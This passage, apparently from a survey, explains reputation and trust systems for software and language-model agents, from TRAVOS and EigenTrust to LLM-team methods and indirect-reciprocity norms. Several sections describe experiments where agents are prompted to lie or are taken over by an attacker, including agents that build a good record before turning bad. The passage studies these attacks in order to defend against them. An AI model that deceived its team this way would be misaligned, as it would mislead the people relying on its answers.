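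Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer estimated each rate from the reports of 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied by reporting a high rate as low and a low rate as high. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the majority's view.

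When half the witnesses lied, both methods still did better than assuming a rate of 0.5 for everyone. When all of them lied, both did worse than that, but TRAVOS made smaller errors and improved with more experience of the witnesses. The majority method didn't improve, because it keeps no record of who was right. It did slightly better than TRAVOS only when all the witnesses made random errors and the consumer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Random errors tend to cancel out, which makes the majority a good guide.

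When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had only ten past interactions with each, using their reports made its estimates worse for a time than relying on its own experience alone. With 20 interactions, this problem disappeared. Alice may not get that many in a large market, because she can check a witness only by dealing with the providers it reports on, and she needs to meet the same witness repeatedly. TRAVOS thus helps when she has little first-hand evidence about providers, but she may not have enough about witnesses to use it well. TRAVOS also assumes that providers never change, so a report that was accurate when Carol gave it can count against her if Bob's work later deteriorates.

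### Combining the ratings of a whole network

In a network of thousands of agents, Alice can't get to know every witness. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) instead assumes that agents that provide good service probably also report honestly. An agent's reputation can then determine how much weight its reports get. This is circular, because reputations are themselves calculated from reports, but a simple calculation resolves the circularity.

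EigenTrust is designed for file-sharing networks, where some members, or peers, spread fake files. Each peer scores every other peer by the number of good downloads it got from that peer minus the number of bad ones, and changes any negative score to zero. It then divides each score by the total of its scores. This gives every peer one unit of trust to distribute, so it can't gain influence by reporting huge numbers.

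Suppose there are three peers:

| Rater | Good minus bad downloads | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 6, C: 2 | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | A: 4, C: −3 | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | A: 1, B: 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

All three start with a score of one third. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the current score of the peer that gives it. In the first round, A receives all of B's third and half of C's, which makes 0.5. B receives three-quarters of A's third and half of C's, or 0.417. C receives only a quarter of A's third, or 0.083. The next rounds use these new scores as weights:

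| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

Another round leaves the final values unchanged. Mathematicians call such a set of values an eigenvector of the table of shares, which is where EigenTrust gets its name. Google's original web ranking, PageRank, uses the same calculation with links in place of ratings. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

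B and C can exploit this calculation by agreeing to give all their trust to each other. A's score then drops to zero after one round, and B and C hold all the trust because they never pass any to A. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a share of the total in every round for pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network. If A is pre-trusted and the reserved share is 0.2, A's score is 0.2 and the pair still has 0.8.

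The pair does so well because A still rates both of them highly. Once they have sent A enough fake files, A's ratings of both fall to zero. The algorithm then assigns A's trust to the pre-trusted peers, in this case A itself. The pair's total shrinks by a fifth each round, from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51 and on towards zero. The defence therefore depends on the pre-trusted peers being honest and judging others well. Kamvar and colleagues stress that these peers must not belong to a group of cheats, but leave open how to choose them.

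The main simulations had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and enough malicious peers to make up as much as 70 per cent of the network. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected members, so that they received many requests, and always sent fake files. Good peers sent a fake file by mistake 5 per cent of the time. When malicious peers made up 40 per cent of the network and vouched for one another, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random. When users were more likely to choose sources with higher EigenTrust scores, about 10 per cent were fake, mostly because of good peers' mistakes.

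Malicious peers did more damage by behaving well some of the time. In a network with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, they did the most damage when half the files they sent were genuine. Fake files then made up 28 per cent of downloads, which is still modest given that more than a quarter of the peers were malicious.

These results depend on the network calculating the scores correctly. Without a central server, peers have to calculate the scores themselves, and a dishonest peer would report a high score for itself. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have several other peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. They acknowledge that a coordinated group making up more than 40 per cent of the network could corrupt the vote, so the results above that level apply to the formula and not to a working network.

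EigenTrust also loses information. B had three more bad downloads than good ones from C, but the formula treats this as if B had never downloaded from C. The scores add up to 1 across the network, so they rank peers without showing whether even the best one is good enough. A beta score of 0.9 predicts success nine times in ten, whereas the average EigenTrust score among 1,000 peers is 0.001, however well they behave. A provider that does excellent work but lies about its competitors also has as much influence as an honest one with the same score. TRAVOS avoids this by keeping a witness's accuracy separate from the quality of its work.

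### Reputation that depends on the topic

The original EigenTrust gives each peer one score, which suits a network where everyone does the same thing. If agents do many kinds of work, a respected medical agent that hires a programmer would pass on its full authority, even though it may know little about code. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) keeps the repeated calculation but gives each agent a list of numbers, or vector, instead of one score. The vector's direction represents the topics the agent is known for, and its length represents how much reputation the agent has.

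A language model converts the text of each interaction into a vector of the same kind, which determines how much reputation the interaction passes on. In a simplified case with only two topics, an agent might have a reputation of 0.9 in medicine and 0.1 in coding. If it hires another agent for a medical task, one version of the formula, called projection, passes on 0.9 before the usual scaling. For a coding task, it passes on only 0.1. The real system uses 384 numbers that don't correspond to named topics. Search queries are also converted into vectors, so a client can describe a task in ordinary words and rank agents by how well their reputations match it.

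TrustFlow can also use negative reports, which EigenTrust discards. A complaint lowers its target's reputation by an amount that depends on the complaint's severity and the reporting agent's own reputation. In the experiments, severe complaints against two malicious agents lowered their reputations by 60 to 66 per cent. TrustFlow replaces EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers with a starting reputation for each agent, based partly on the agent's own public content, so newcomers start with some reputation.

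Seliuchenko simulated 50 agents in eight fields, with 70 interactions that had readable text and 612 that did not, such as encrypted calls. The system guessed the topic of each unreadable interaction from the two agents' profiles. Seliuchenko then ran ten search queries and measured how many of the top five agents for each worked in the right field. With projection, 78 per cent did. More data helped more than a better formula. When the number of readable interactions rose from 70 to 156, projection without the unreadable ones improved from 68 to 78 per cent.

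With ten queries and five places each, replacing one agent in one list can change the score by two percentage points, so small differences between versions mean little. More basically, the test counted an agent as correct if its field matched the query, even if its work was poor. It measured whether TrustFlow finds medical agents for medical questions, regardless of whether they are good. Seliuchenko also did not run EigenTrust, PageRank or a plain search of the agents' descriptions on the same data, so the benefit of passing reputation through the network is unknown.

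### Reports among language-model agents

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, introduced in the first section as an example of distributed reputation, returns to personal records like those of REGRET and TRAVOS. In its system, RAPS, Alice keeps three records for every other agent: her own judgments of its work, its credibility as a witness, and its overall reputation. All three use beta scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9, but they count misbehaviour, so a low score is good.

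When Bob sends Alice a message, a language model acting as her "watchdog" checks it for factual errors and other faults, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1. The verdict updates her own record of Bob and his overall reputation. Alice may then ask a few witnesses for their first-hand records of him. She accepts a report if she already trusts the witness, or if the report is close enough to her current view of Bob.

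"Close enough" depends on how much evidence there is. The test divides the gap between the two scores by their combined uncertainty and compares the result with a fixed limit, say 2. Suppose Alice has seen Bob misbehave in two of ten cases and Carol reports that he misbehaved in eight of ten. The gap is 2.9 times the uncertainty, so Alice rejects Carol's report. If Alice had no evidence about Bob, she would start from a neutral score, the gap would be only 0.8 times the uncertainty, and she would accept the same report.

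This test gives a quick answer, whereas TRAVOS has to wait for later outcomes. But the test can't distinguish a liar from a witness with important news. If Bob has just started to cheat and Carol is the first to notice, her warning will differ sharply from Alice's good opinion of him. Alice will reject the warning, unless she already trusts Carol, and will lower Carol's credibility.

Alice multiplies the counts in an accepted report by a number below 1 before adding them to Bob's reputation. This limits the influence of each witness but not their combined influence. If the multiplier is 0.1, ten witnesses with records as long as Alice's together have as much influence as she does. A witness also reports its whole record each time, so if Alice asks Carol about Bob twice, she counts Carol's older observations twice.

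To test the system, its designers gave teams of agents 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects. They instructed some of the agents to lie. The table shows the percentage of questions that each team answered correctly, with and without the reputation system:

| Truthful agents | Lying agents | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
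| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

The difference is two questions when no agent lies and 76 when three of the five do. The second difference is far too large to be due to chance. A method in which agents debate until they agree scored only 30.7 per cent with three liars, because the liars outnumbered the honest agents.

The experiment does not show that witness reports helped. None of the tests removed the reports while keeping the agents' own judgments, and the published pseudocode includes only the update from those judgments. The watchdog alone may explain the results. It runs on the same language model as the agents, and that model answered 81.7 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, so it could recognise many wrong answers without help. Witness reports would matter more for work that is hard to check, such as the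 security audit.

### Comparing the models

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market they built themselves, and Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in one of their own. Results from different simulators can't show which model is better, because each designer decides how often agents meet, how they lie and what counts as success. In 2005, an international group of researchers proposed a shared test, the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, and competitions using it ran from 2006 to 2008.

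Each entrant wrote a program that played an art appraiser. Clients paid the appraisers to value paintings from different eras, and each appraiser knew some eras better than others. An appraiser could buy opinions from its rivals on paintings outside its expertise, as well as information about how reliable those rivals were. The sellers could lie about both. Appraisers whose valuations were more accurate attracted more clients in later rounds, and the appraiser with the most money at the end won.

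The competition put every program under the same rules, but a program's earnings depended on much more than its trust model. Each program also had to decide how many opinions to buy, how much to spend on the opinions it sold and whether to deceive its rivals. The first winner came from the University of Southampton, where researchers had developed both FIRE and TRAVOS, but its victory doesn't show that either model is better than REGRET.

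The game was also a poor test of witness reports. A fairly small group of appraisers traded with one another round after round, and they learned each painting's true value soon after buying opinions about it. First-hand evidence was easy to get, so an appraiser had little need to ask others whom to believe. In an open market, where most partners are strangers and the quality of work may stay unclear for months, the same programs could rank quite differently.

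## How do scores decide who deals with whom?

A score alone doesn't determine a choice. Suppose Alice needs a security audit and has calculated beta scores for three providers from her own dealings with them. X has a long, mostly good record, Y has a short, perfect one, and Z has almost no record.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad jobs | 90 and 10 | 10 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Beta score | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
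| Price | $5 | $6 | $4 |
| Chance of selection, in proportion to score | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.20 | 1.89 | 2.38 |

Depending on the rule she uses, any of the three could get the job.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is a minimum score. Alice rejects every provider below it and chooses among the rest on other grounds, such as price. The right minimum depends on the stakes. If a good audit leaves her $10 better off and a bad one costs her $40, she breaks even when the chance of success is 40 / (10 + 40), or 0.8. X and Y both pass, so she hires X, the cheaper one. If a bad audit would cost her $190, the minimum rises to 0.95 and she hires nobody.

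If Alice picks the provider with the highest score, Y gets the job. This rule always selects a provider, even when all of them are bad, so it makes sense to combine it with a minimum score. It also ignores that Y's score is based on ten jobs and X's on a hundred. A cautious client can subtract a margin for uncertainty. If Alice subtracts one standard deviation from each score, X has 0.86 and Y has 0.84, so X gets the job.

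Alice can also choose at random, with each provider's chance proportional to its score, much as users did in the EigenTrust simulations. This keeps the top provider from getting every request. But the scores in this example are so close together that Z gets a quarter of the jobs, although its record suggests that it will fail at two in five of them. Raising each score to the tenth power first would cut Z's share to less than 1 per cent.

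The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deliberately favours providers that the client knows little about. It comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*, use a version of it to pick language-model agents for a team. Leaving out the price, their formula is

reputation + √(*γ* ln *N* / *n*)

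Here *n* is how often the client has chosen this agent, *N* is how often it has chosen any agent, and *γ*, conventionally 2, sets the size of the bonus for being little known. Z's bonus is then 1.78, compared with 0.97 for Y and 0.31 for X, so Z gets the audit. If Z fails at this job and the next one, its total drops below Y's and Alice chooses Y. The bonus of an agent that gets no work keeps growing slowly as others get more, so no agent is permanently excluded.

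In this example, the bonuses matter more than the scores. With a *γ* of 0.02, the bonuses would be a tenth as large, and Y would get the job. A large bonus suits a client that expects to make thousands of similar choices and can tolerate some bad ones early on.

### Early luck and newcomers

Alice learns only about the providers she hires, so each choice affects the evidence for the next. Suppose Bob succeeds at 95 per cent of his jobs and Carol at 70 per cent, and Alice has never dealt with either. She tries Bob first, and he fails. His score falls to 0.33, while Carol's is still 0.50. If Alice always picks the highest score, she now goes to Carol and will return to Bob only if Carol's score falls below his. There is about a 10 per cent chance that this ever happens. Otherwise, Carol's score settles near 0.70, Bob's stays at 0.33, and Alice has no reason to suspect a mistake.

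Reports from other clients could correct her view of Bob if they had tried him themselves. But if everyone follows the same public score, one early failure can drive away all of Bob's potential clients at once. If scores drift back to neutral, as Cairn's do, Bob would eventually get another chance, but so would agents that deserve their bad scores.

Newcomers can face this problem before they have failed at anything. If they start at 0.5 and every client requires 0.8, they can't get the work they need to reach 0.8. Somebody has to hire them on little evidence, and that costs money. At Alice's stakes, hiring Z instead of Y loses her almost $16 on average. Given Z's record, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that its true success rate is higher than Y's score of 0.92. Trying Z makes sense only if Alice has a great many audits ahead or can start it on a small job where failure costs little.

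A public score also gives each client a reason to wait for someone else to try a newcomer first, because the client who goes first takes the risk while everyone learns from the result. The problem disappears when one party makes all the choices, since that party benefits from everything it learns.

In DRF, a core agent picks the team for each task. The team members propose answers and rate one another's, and ratings from members with higher reputations carry more weight. Reputations run from 0 to 1, and a rater's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reputation, so the most trusted rater counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.5. An answer that meets the task's standard closes part of the gap between the agent's reputation and 1, and agents that reach 0.9 qualify for the team automatically. With the default settings,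 an agent whose answers always score 0.9 reaches that threshold in 18 rounds.

To test DRF, Lou and colleagues built pools of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted roughly 30 per cent of the agents to perform well, 30 per cent to perform badly and the rest to be mediocre. On a set of programming problems, DRF's teams of three solved 84.3 per cent when the core agent had six agents to choose from and 92.9 per cent when it had 18. The best rival system, DyLAN, solved 80.2 and 88.3 per cent. It also has agents rate one another but doesn't keep the poor ones off later teams. On logic puzzles, with teams of five chosen from 18 agents, DRF scored 70.5 per cent and DyLAN 66.2. Some of the benefit of a larger pool comes from having more strong agents, since a pool of six has only about two, too few to fill a team of three.

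These results support filtering by reputation, but they provide little evidence about UCB, because Lou and colleagues did not compare it with picking the agent with the highest reputation. It's also unclear exactly which rules they ran. The published selection formula adds an agent's cost to its total, which would favour expensive agents, although the aim is to save money. The published penalty for a poor answer gets smaller as the answer gets worse, while the text describes a penalty that gets larger.

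### How choosing partners changes behaviour

So far, each provider's reliability has been fixed, but an agent that depends on others to choose it may also change its behaviour to attract them. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) studied this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using small neural networks that played a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. When one agent defected against a cooperator, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

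In every round, each agent picked a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played once. Agents could see only each other's most recent move, which amounts to a reputation score with a forgetting factor of 0. They learned through Q-learning: each agent estimated the long-run reward of every available action, usually took the action with the highest estimate, and corrected the estimate afterwards. It acted at random 5 per cent of the time when playing and 10 per cent when choosing a partner. Its only reward was its own payoff from the games.

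When the researchers paired the agents at random, they all soon learned to defect and never stopped. When the agents could choose their partners, they also started by defecting. After about 2,500 rounds of training, they had become better at finding cooperators, whom they then exploited. But cooperators therefore got far more games than defectors. Agents gradually learned to cooperate with partners that had cooperated last time and to defect against the others, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. By round 10,000, 90 per cent of the partners they picked had cooperated in their previous game. From about round 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

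When an agent defected to punish a cheat, fewer agents picked the punisher in the next round because it looked the same as the cheat. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most, but they relied on the tit-for-tat players to keep defectors in check. If the record also showed whom an agent had defected against, other agents could tell punishment from cheating.

Agents that behaved randomly more often went through the early stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little random behaviour, they never reached widespread cooperation, even when Anastassacos and colleagues doubled the length of training. An agent in a population of defectors has to try cooperating occasionally to discover the benefits, but once everyone cooperates, random behaviour disrupts that cooperation.

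In a real market, both sides usually have a choice, so a good provider can turn down a client that pays late. This design didn't let chosen partners refuse, and neither did a later one in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), where a partner chosen by reputation has to play at least ten rounds with the agent that chose it. A defector in these simulations can therefore always find someone to play with, even if nobody chooses it.

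In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let people cut ties. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the set-up in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Volunteers played online in groups of about 20, and each started with links to around a fifth of the others. In every round, a player could pay 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or pay nothing. The choice applied to all neighbours, so nobody could refuse to help one defector while still helping the rest.

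In some groups the links never changed. In others, the experimenters selected a share of all pairs after each round, told one member of each selected pair what the other had just done, and let that member make or break the link. Cooperation declined over time both with fixed links and when they selected 10 per cent of pairs, but held steady when they selected 30 per cent. Players tended to drop defectors and link up with cooperators.

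Ten per cent was too little, probably because a defector could expect to keep most of its neighbours until the game ended. In each round, a player with a defecting neighbour had a one-in-ten chance that the pair would come up and then an even chance of being the one to decide, or 5 per cent overall. At the higher rate, the chance was 15 per cent. The game had a one-in-five chance of ending after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average.

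Jordan and colleagues analysed the same data and found that defectors in the fast-changing groups were fairly likely to switch to cooperation regardless of what their current neighbours did. They suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners, although neighbours' behaviour still had some influence over the game as a whole. Software agents can change suppliers at every purchase if their operators let them, which should make the threat of leaving stronger than it was for these volunteers. RepuNet, a system for language-model agents, lets them cut ties with partners with poor reputations.

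### What a record is worth

The 8.1 per cent premium for an established eBay seller comes from an experiment reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006). One of the researchers, John Swanson, was a dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He paired similar lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities. The random assignment removed a weakness of earlier studies, in which sellers with better ratings might also have had better goods or written better descriptions.

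Across 198 pairs, the established identity sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new ones 56 per cent. The premium takes both prices and unsold lots into account, and was worth about $1.23 on a typical sale of $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from just below zero to about 18 per cent. Some of the premium may reflect personal trust instead of the public score, because people who had already bought from Swanson and rated him made up 17 per cent of the bidders on lots listed under his established identity, compared with 11 per cent on the others.

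A premium for established sellers means that newcomers have to sell for less until they have a record. Without this discount, a seller with bad ratings could return under a new name without losing anything. On eBay the discount didn't go away quickly. The new identities collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings over the twelve weeks, but Resnick and colleagues found no sign that these raised what buyers were willing to pay.

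The researchers then bought some lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints about each. In a further 35 pairs, identities with complaints sold 40 per cent of their lots and identities without them sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but buyers had good reason to react strongly. In older eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 per cent of their sales. The rate was 2.5 per cent for those with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating.

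Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. The auction page showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click through to read more. A later study they cite found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it. A program can easily read a seller's whole history, so an early complaint could hurt a new agent far more than it hurt these postcard sellers. That would deter cheating, but it would also do more harm to honest newcomers who have bad luck.

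### Adjusting limits and oversight

A client can vary its trust by limiting how much it puts at risk with each provider. If Alice is willing to lose $1 on average through failure, she can give Y a job that puts $12 at stake, since Y's score implies a failure rate of 8 per cent. By the same calculation, her limit is $9 for X and $2.50 for Z. Z gets a chance to build a record, and Alice learns about Z while risking little. The value-imbalance problem remains, since a patient cheat can raise its limit by doing small jobs honestly.

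Scores can also control what an agent may access. Besides the spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents with little reputation, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents above a certain score standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For work in hospitals or critical infrastructure, a good score wouldn't be enough. An agent would get access only for its current task and only until it finished, in some cases after a human approved the request. An agent that passed part of a job to another could hand over only the permissions that part required.

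Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that would cancel an agent's permissions at once if its score dropped suddenly, including permissions it had passed on to others. Setting the trigger is difficult. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one failure after a long unbroken run of success lowers an agent's score from 0.92 to 0.83, and a second lowers it to 0.76. A system that waited for two failures in a row would give an agent that had turned bad another job after its first failure, while an honest agent with a 10 per cent failure rate would still trigger it about once in every 110 jobs. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a task could pass back and forth between agents that are only marginally qualified for it. They suggest slower score updates and waiting periods before an agent can bid again. They report no tests of any of these rules.

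### Weighting answers by past performance

When several agents have answered the same question, their scores can determine how much each answer counts, most obviously through a vote weighted by reputation. But if three agents have a weight of 3 each and the other seven have a weight of 1 each, the three can outvote the seven even when the seven are right. Agents could behave well until they had that much weight and then use it to make a false answer win.

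*MiniRep* describes a system that judges an agent's current answer as well as its history. The system checks how far each answer agrees with the others, uses a small language model to assess whether it is correct, and looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. A suspicious answer loses weight no matter how good the agent's record is. The system also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, because their agreement is not independent evidence. It then combines the answers of seven of the ten agents.

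The researchers tested it on 100 competition mathematics problems, using several mixes of strong and weak models. In the attacked runs, three of the ten agents were under an attacker's control. Accuracy averaged over all runs was as follows:

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% |
| Best alternative | 59.25% | 54.37% |

MiniRep beat all seven alternatives in 84 of 112 combinations of attack, team and choice of corrupted agents. Results on other tasks were mixed. In Python programming, it scored 77.75 per cent without an attack, below the 79.50 per cent of a simple majority vote, and with an attack it led the best alternative by only 0.23 points. Systems that rely on history have the most difficulty with attackers that build up a good record before turning bad. Against these attackers, in eight programming tests with a mostly strong team, MiniRep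 won five, tied two and lost one. It won by one to three problems in a hundred.

It's hard to tell how much the agents' records contributed. MiniRep also checks the current answers for errors or manipulation before combining them, which none of the alternatives did, and the main comparison did not test these checks separately from its reputation scores. On the mathematics problems without an attack, the best alternative was the majority vote, which ignores reputation but beat four reputation systems, including the beta score and EigenTrust. Under attack, the beta score did best among the alternatives, which suggests that past performance is more useful for limiting the influence of dishonest agents than for improving the decisions of honest ones.

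## When does a reputation make cooperation pay?

An agent with a bad record loses business when others can choose their partners. Often they can't, because a scheduler assigns the jobs or only one provider is free. A record can still influence behaviour then if agents help partners with good records and refuse those with bad ones. The donation game from the first section is simple enough to show exactly when this makes helping worthwhile.

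### The basic condition

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the game in which agents take turns giving and receiving. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient, and the donor can give up *c* so that the recipient gains *b*. Each agent switches roles in the next round. No two agents meet twice, so only indirect reciprocity can reward a donor.

The discount factor, *γ*, measures how much an agent values the next round compared with the current one. If *γ* is 0.9, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now. The factor can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

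Suppose everyone's record is public, and nobody ever helps an agent that has refused to help. If Alice refuses when it is her turn to give, she saves *c* but never receives anything again. She then has no reason to help anyone later, so her total from that point on is 0. If she helps every time, she pays *c* now, receives *b* in the next round, pays *c* in the round after that, and so on. Her total is

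−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + *γ*³*b* − … = (*γb* − *c*) / (1 − *γ*²)

This is at least 0 when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*. Each act of help costs *c* and brings in *b* one round later, so Alice only has to check that *b*, discounted for the wait, covers the cost. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one third:

| Discount factor | Alice's total if she always helps | Her total if she refuses |
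|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.95 | 0 |

Helping is also worth less to Alice the longer she waits for help in return. If she receives help ten rounds after giving it, the benefit is multiplied by 0.9 ten times and falls from 3 to 1.05, just above the cost of helping. After eleven rounds it is 0.94, which is below the cost. An agent that rarely needs help therefore has less reason to protect its record.

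### Known endings and secret refusals

If everyone knows that the game will end after round 100, donors in that round won't need a good record later, so they refuse to help, whatever the recipient's record. A good record is therefore no use going into round 100, so donors in round 99 refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody ever helps. An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, the game will almost certainly be over within 100 rounds, but in every round donors may still need a good record later.

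Secrecy also removes the incentive to help. If only the recipient sees what Alice did, and the two never meet again, her choice can't affect how anyone treats her later, so refusing leaves her better off by *c*.

Zhu and colleagues show that cooperation can also last without everyone watching every interaction, if each recipient publishes a truthful report. In their model, a recipient earns the same whether it tells the truth or lies, so a self-interested recipient wouldn't report at all if writing a report took even a little effort.

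| End of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Everyone | No |
| Unknown | Only the recipient | No |
| Unknown | Everyone | Yes, if *γ* is at least *c*/*b* |
| Unknown | Everyone, from the recipient's truthful report | Yes, if *γ* is at least *c*/*b* |

The proof by Zhu and colleagues for public records relies on the threat that all agents will stop helping one another for good after a single refusal. The threat is credible because nobody gains by helping once everyone else has stopped. But one mistake would end cooperation for the whole population.

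The rule for published reports is milder, and donors refuse only recipients whom someone has reported for refusing. The proof for this rule has a gap. Suppose Alice has a clean record and meets Bob, who once refused to help. The rule tells her to refuse him. If she does, Bob truthfully reports her refusal and nobody helps her again. With a discount factor of 0.9, she gets 0 by following the rule and 8.95 by helping Bob, so she would rather help him. If everyone does the same, Bob loses nothing by refusing. To close the gap, agents must ignore refusals aimed at someone with a bad record.

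### Image scoring

Biologists encountered this difficulty long before language-model agents existed. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave every player a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. Each player has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, much as agents might copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

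In one simulation of 100 players, helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each player took part in only 2.5 encounters per generation on average. After 166 generations, all the players had a threshold of 0, meaning that they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as refused.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out how widely records have to be known. In a simpler model, a score reflects only a player's last action as a donor. A donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperation can be stable only if

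*q* > *c*/*b*

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, cooperation pays only if donors know more than a third of the records. Refusing to help hurts a player only with donors who have heard about it, so it lowers the help the player can expect next time by *qb*, where *q* is the share of records donors know, and not by the full *b*. In the game with alternating roles, the benefit also arrives a round late, so *γq* must be at least *c*/*b*. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, donors must know at least 37 per cent of the records.

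Players must also meet often enough for their records to matter. For the same cost and benefit, Nowak and Sigmund's formula requires more than 2 rounds on average if donors know every record, more than 5 if they know half, and more than 11 if they know 40 per cent.

Information is harder to spread in large groups. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen players saw each encounter. Players with cooperative thresholds made up an average of 90 per cent of the population when it had 20 members, 47 per cent when it had 50 and 18 per cent when it had 100. A published score avoids this problem because anyone can look it up.

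Under image scoring, a player that refuses to help a defector lowers its own score, a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged. If a donor's last action determines its record, Alice saves 1 by refusing Bob but gives up a benefit worth 2.7 in the next round. Players that help everybody don't incur this loss, and in the long simulations they gradually spread among the players that discriminated between good and bad records. Once too few discriminators were left, defectors could exploit the unconditional helpers and take over, until discriminators drove them out and the cycle began again. The neural networks in the previous section had the same problem, because those that punished a cheat looked like cheats themselves.

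In a marketplace the flaw may not matter much, because a provider that turns down a job from a known cheat usually gets no rating for it. The flaw matters where refusals are recorded or the rejected client can leave a complaint.

### Taking the recipient into account

A social norm, in this literature, is the rule that says which actions earn a good or a bad reputation. An agent also needs an action rule, which tells it whether to help, given the reputations involved. Image scoring is a norm that considers only what the donor did. Other norms also consider whom the donor did it to. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, single out one called stern judging. The table compares the reputation a donor ends up with under stern judging, image scoring with two levels, and a more lenient norm, simple standing:

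| What the donor does | Stern judging | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | **Bad** | Good | Good |
| Refuses a bad recipient | **Good** | Bad | Good |

Under stern judging, Alice keeps her good reputation by refusing to help Bob, who defected. If she helps him, her payoff falls by 1 and she gets a bad reputation. Punishing a defector is now in her own interest, so the threat of punishment is credible.

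Bob can also recover by helping a good recipient once. This lowers his payoff by 1, and donors will help him again from the next round. He therefore loses only one round's benefit for one mistake, rather than all future help. The basic condition is unchanged, since refusing a good recipient still saves *c* and loses *b* one round later.

Simple standing doesn't penalise Alice for helping Bob, but she gains nothing by it and has to give something up, so she refuses. Both norms require more information than an ordinary rating system collects. Whoever updates Alice's reputation has to know what Bob's was when they met, and a plain count of good and bad outcomes doesn't record that.

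### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation, in papers published in 2004 and 2006. They assumed that a reputation is either good or bad and that everyone agrees on it. A norm could depend on the donor's action, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. Combining every norm with every possible action rule gives 4,096 strategies. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, eight of the norms, known as the leading eight, could maintain full cooperation and keep out free riders.

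In the central cases, all eight agree that donors should help good recipients, and that helping one earns a good reputation while refusing one earns a bad reputation. They also agree that a good donor should refuse a bad recipient and stays good when it does.

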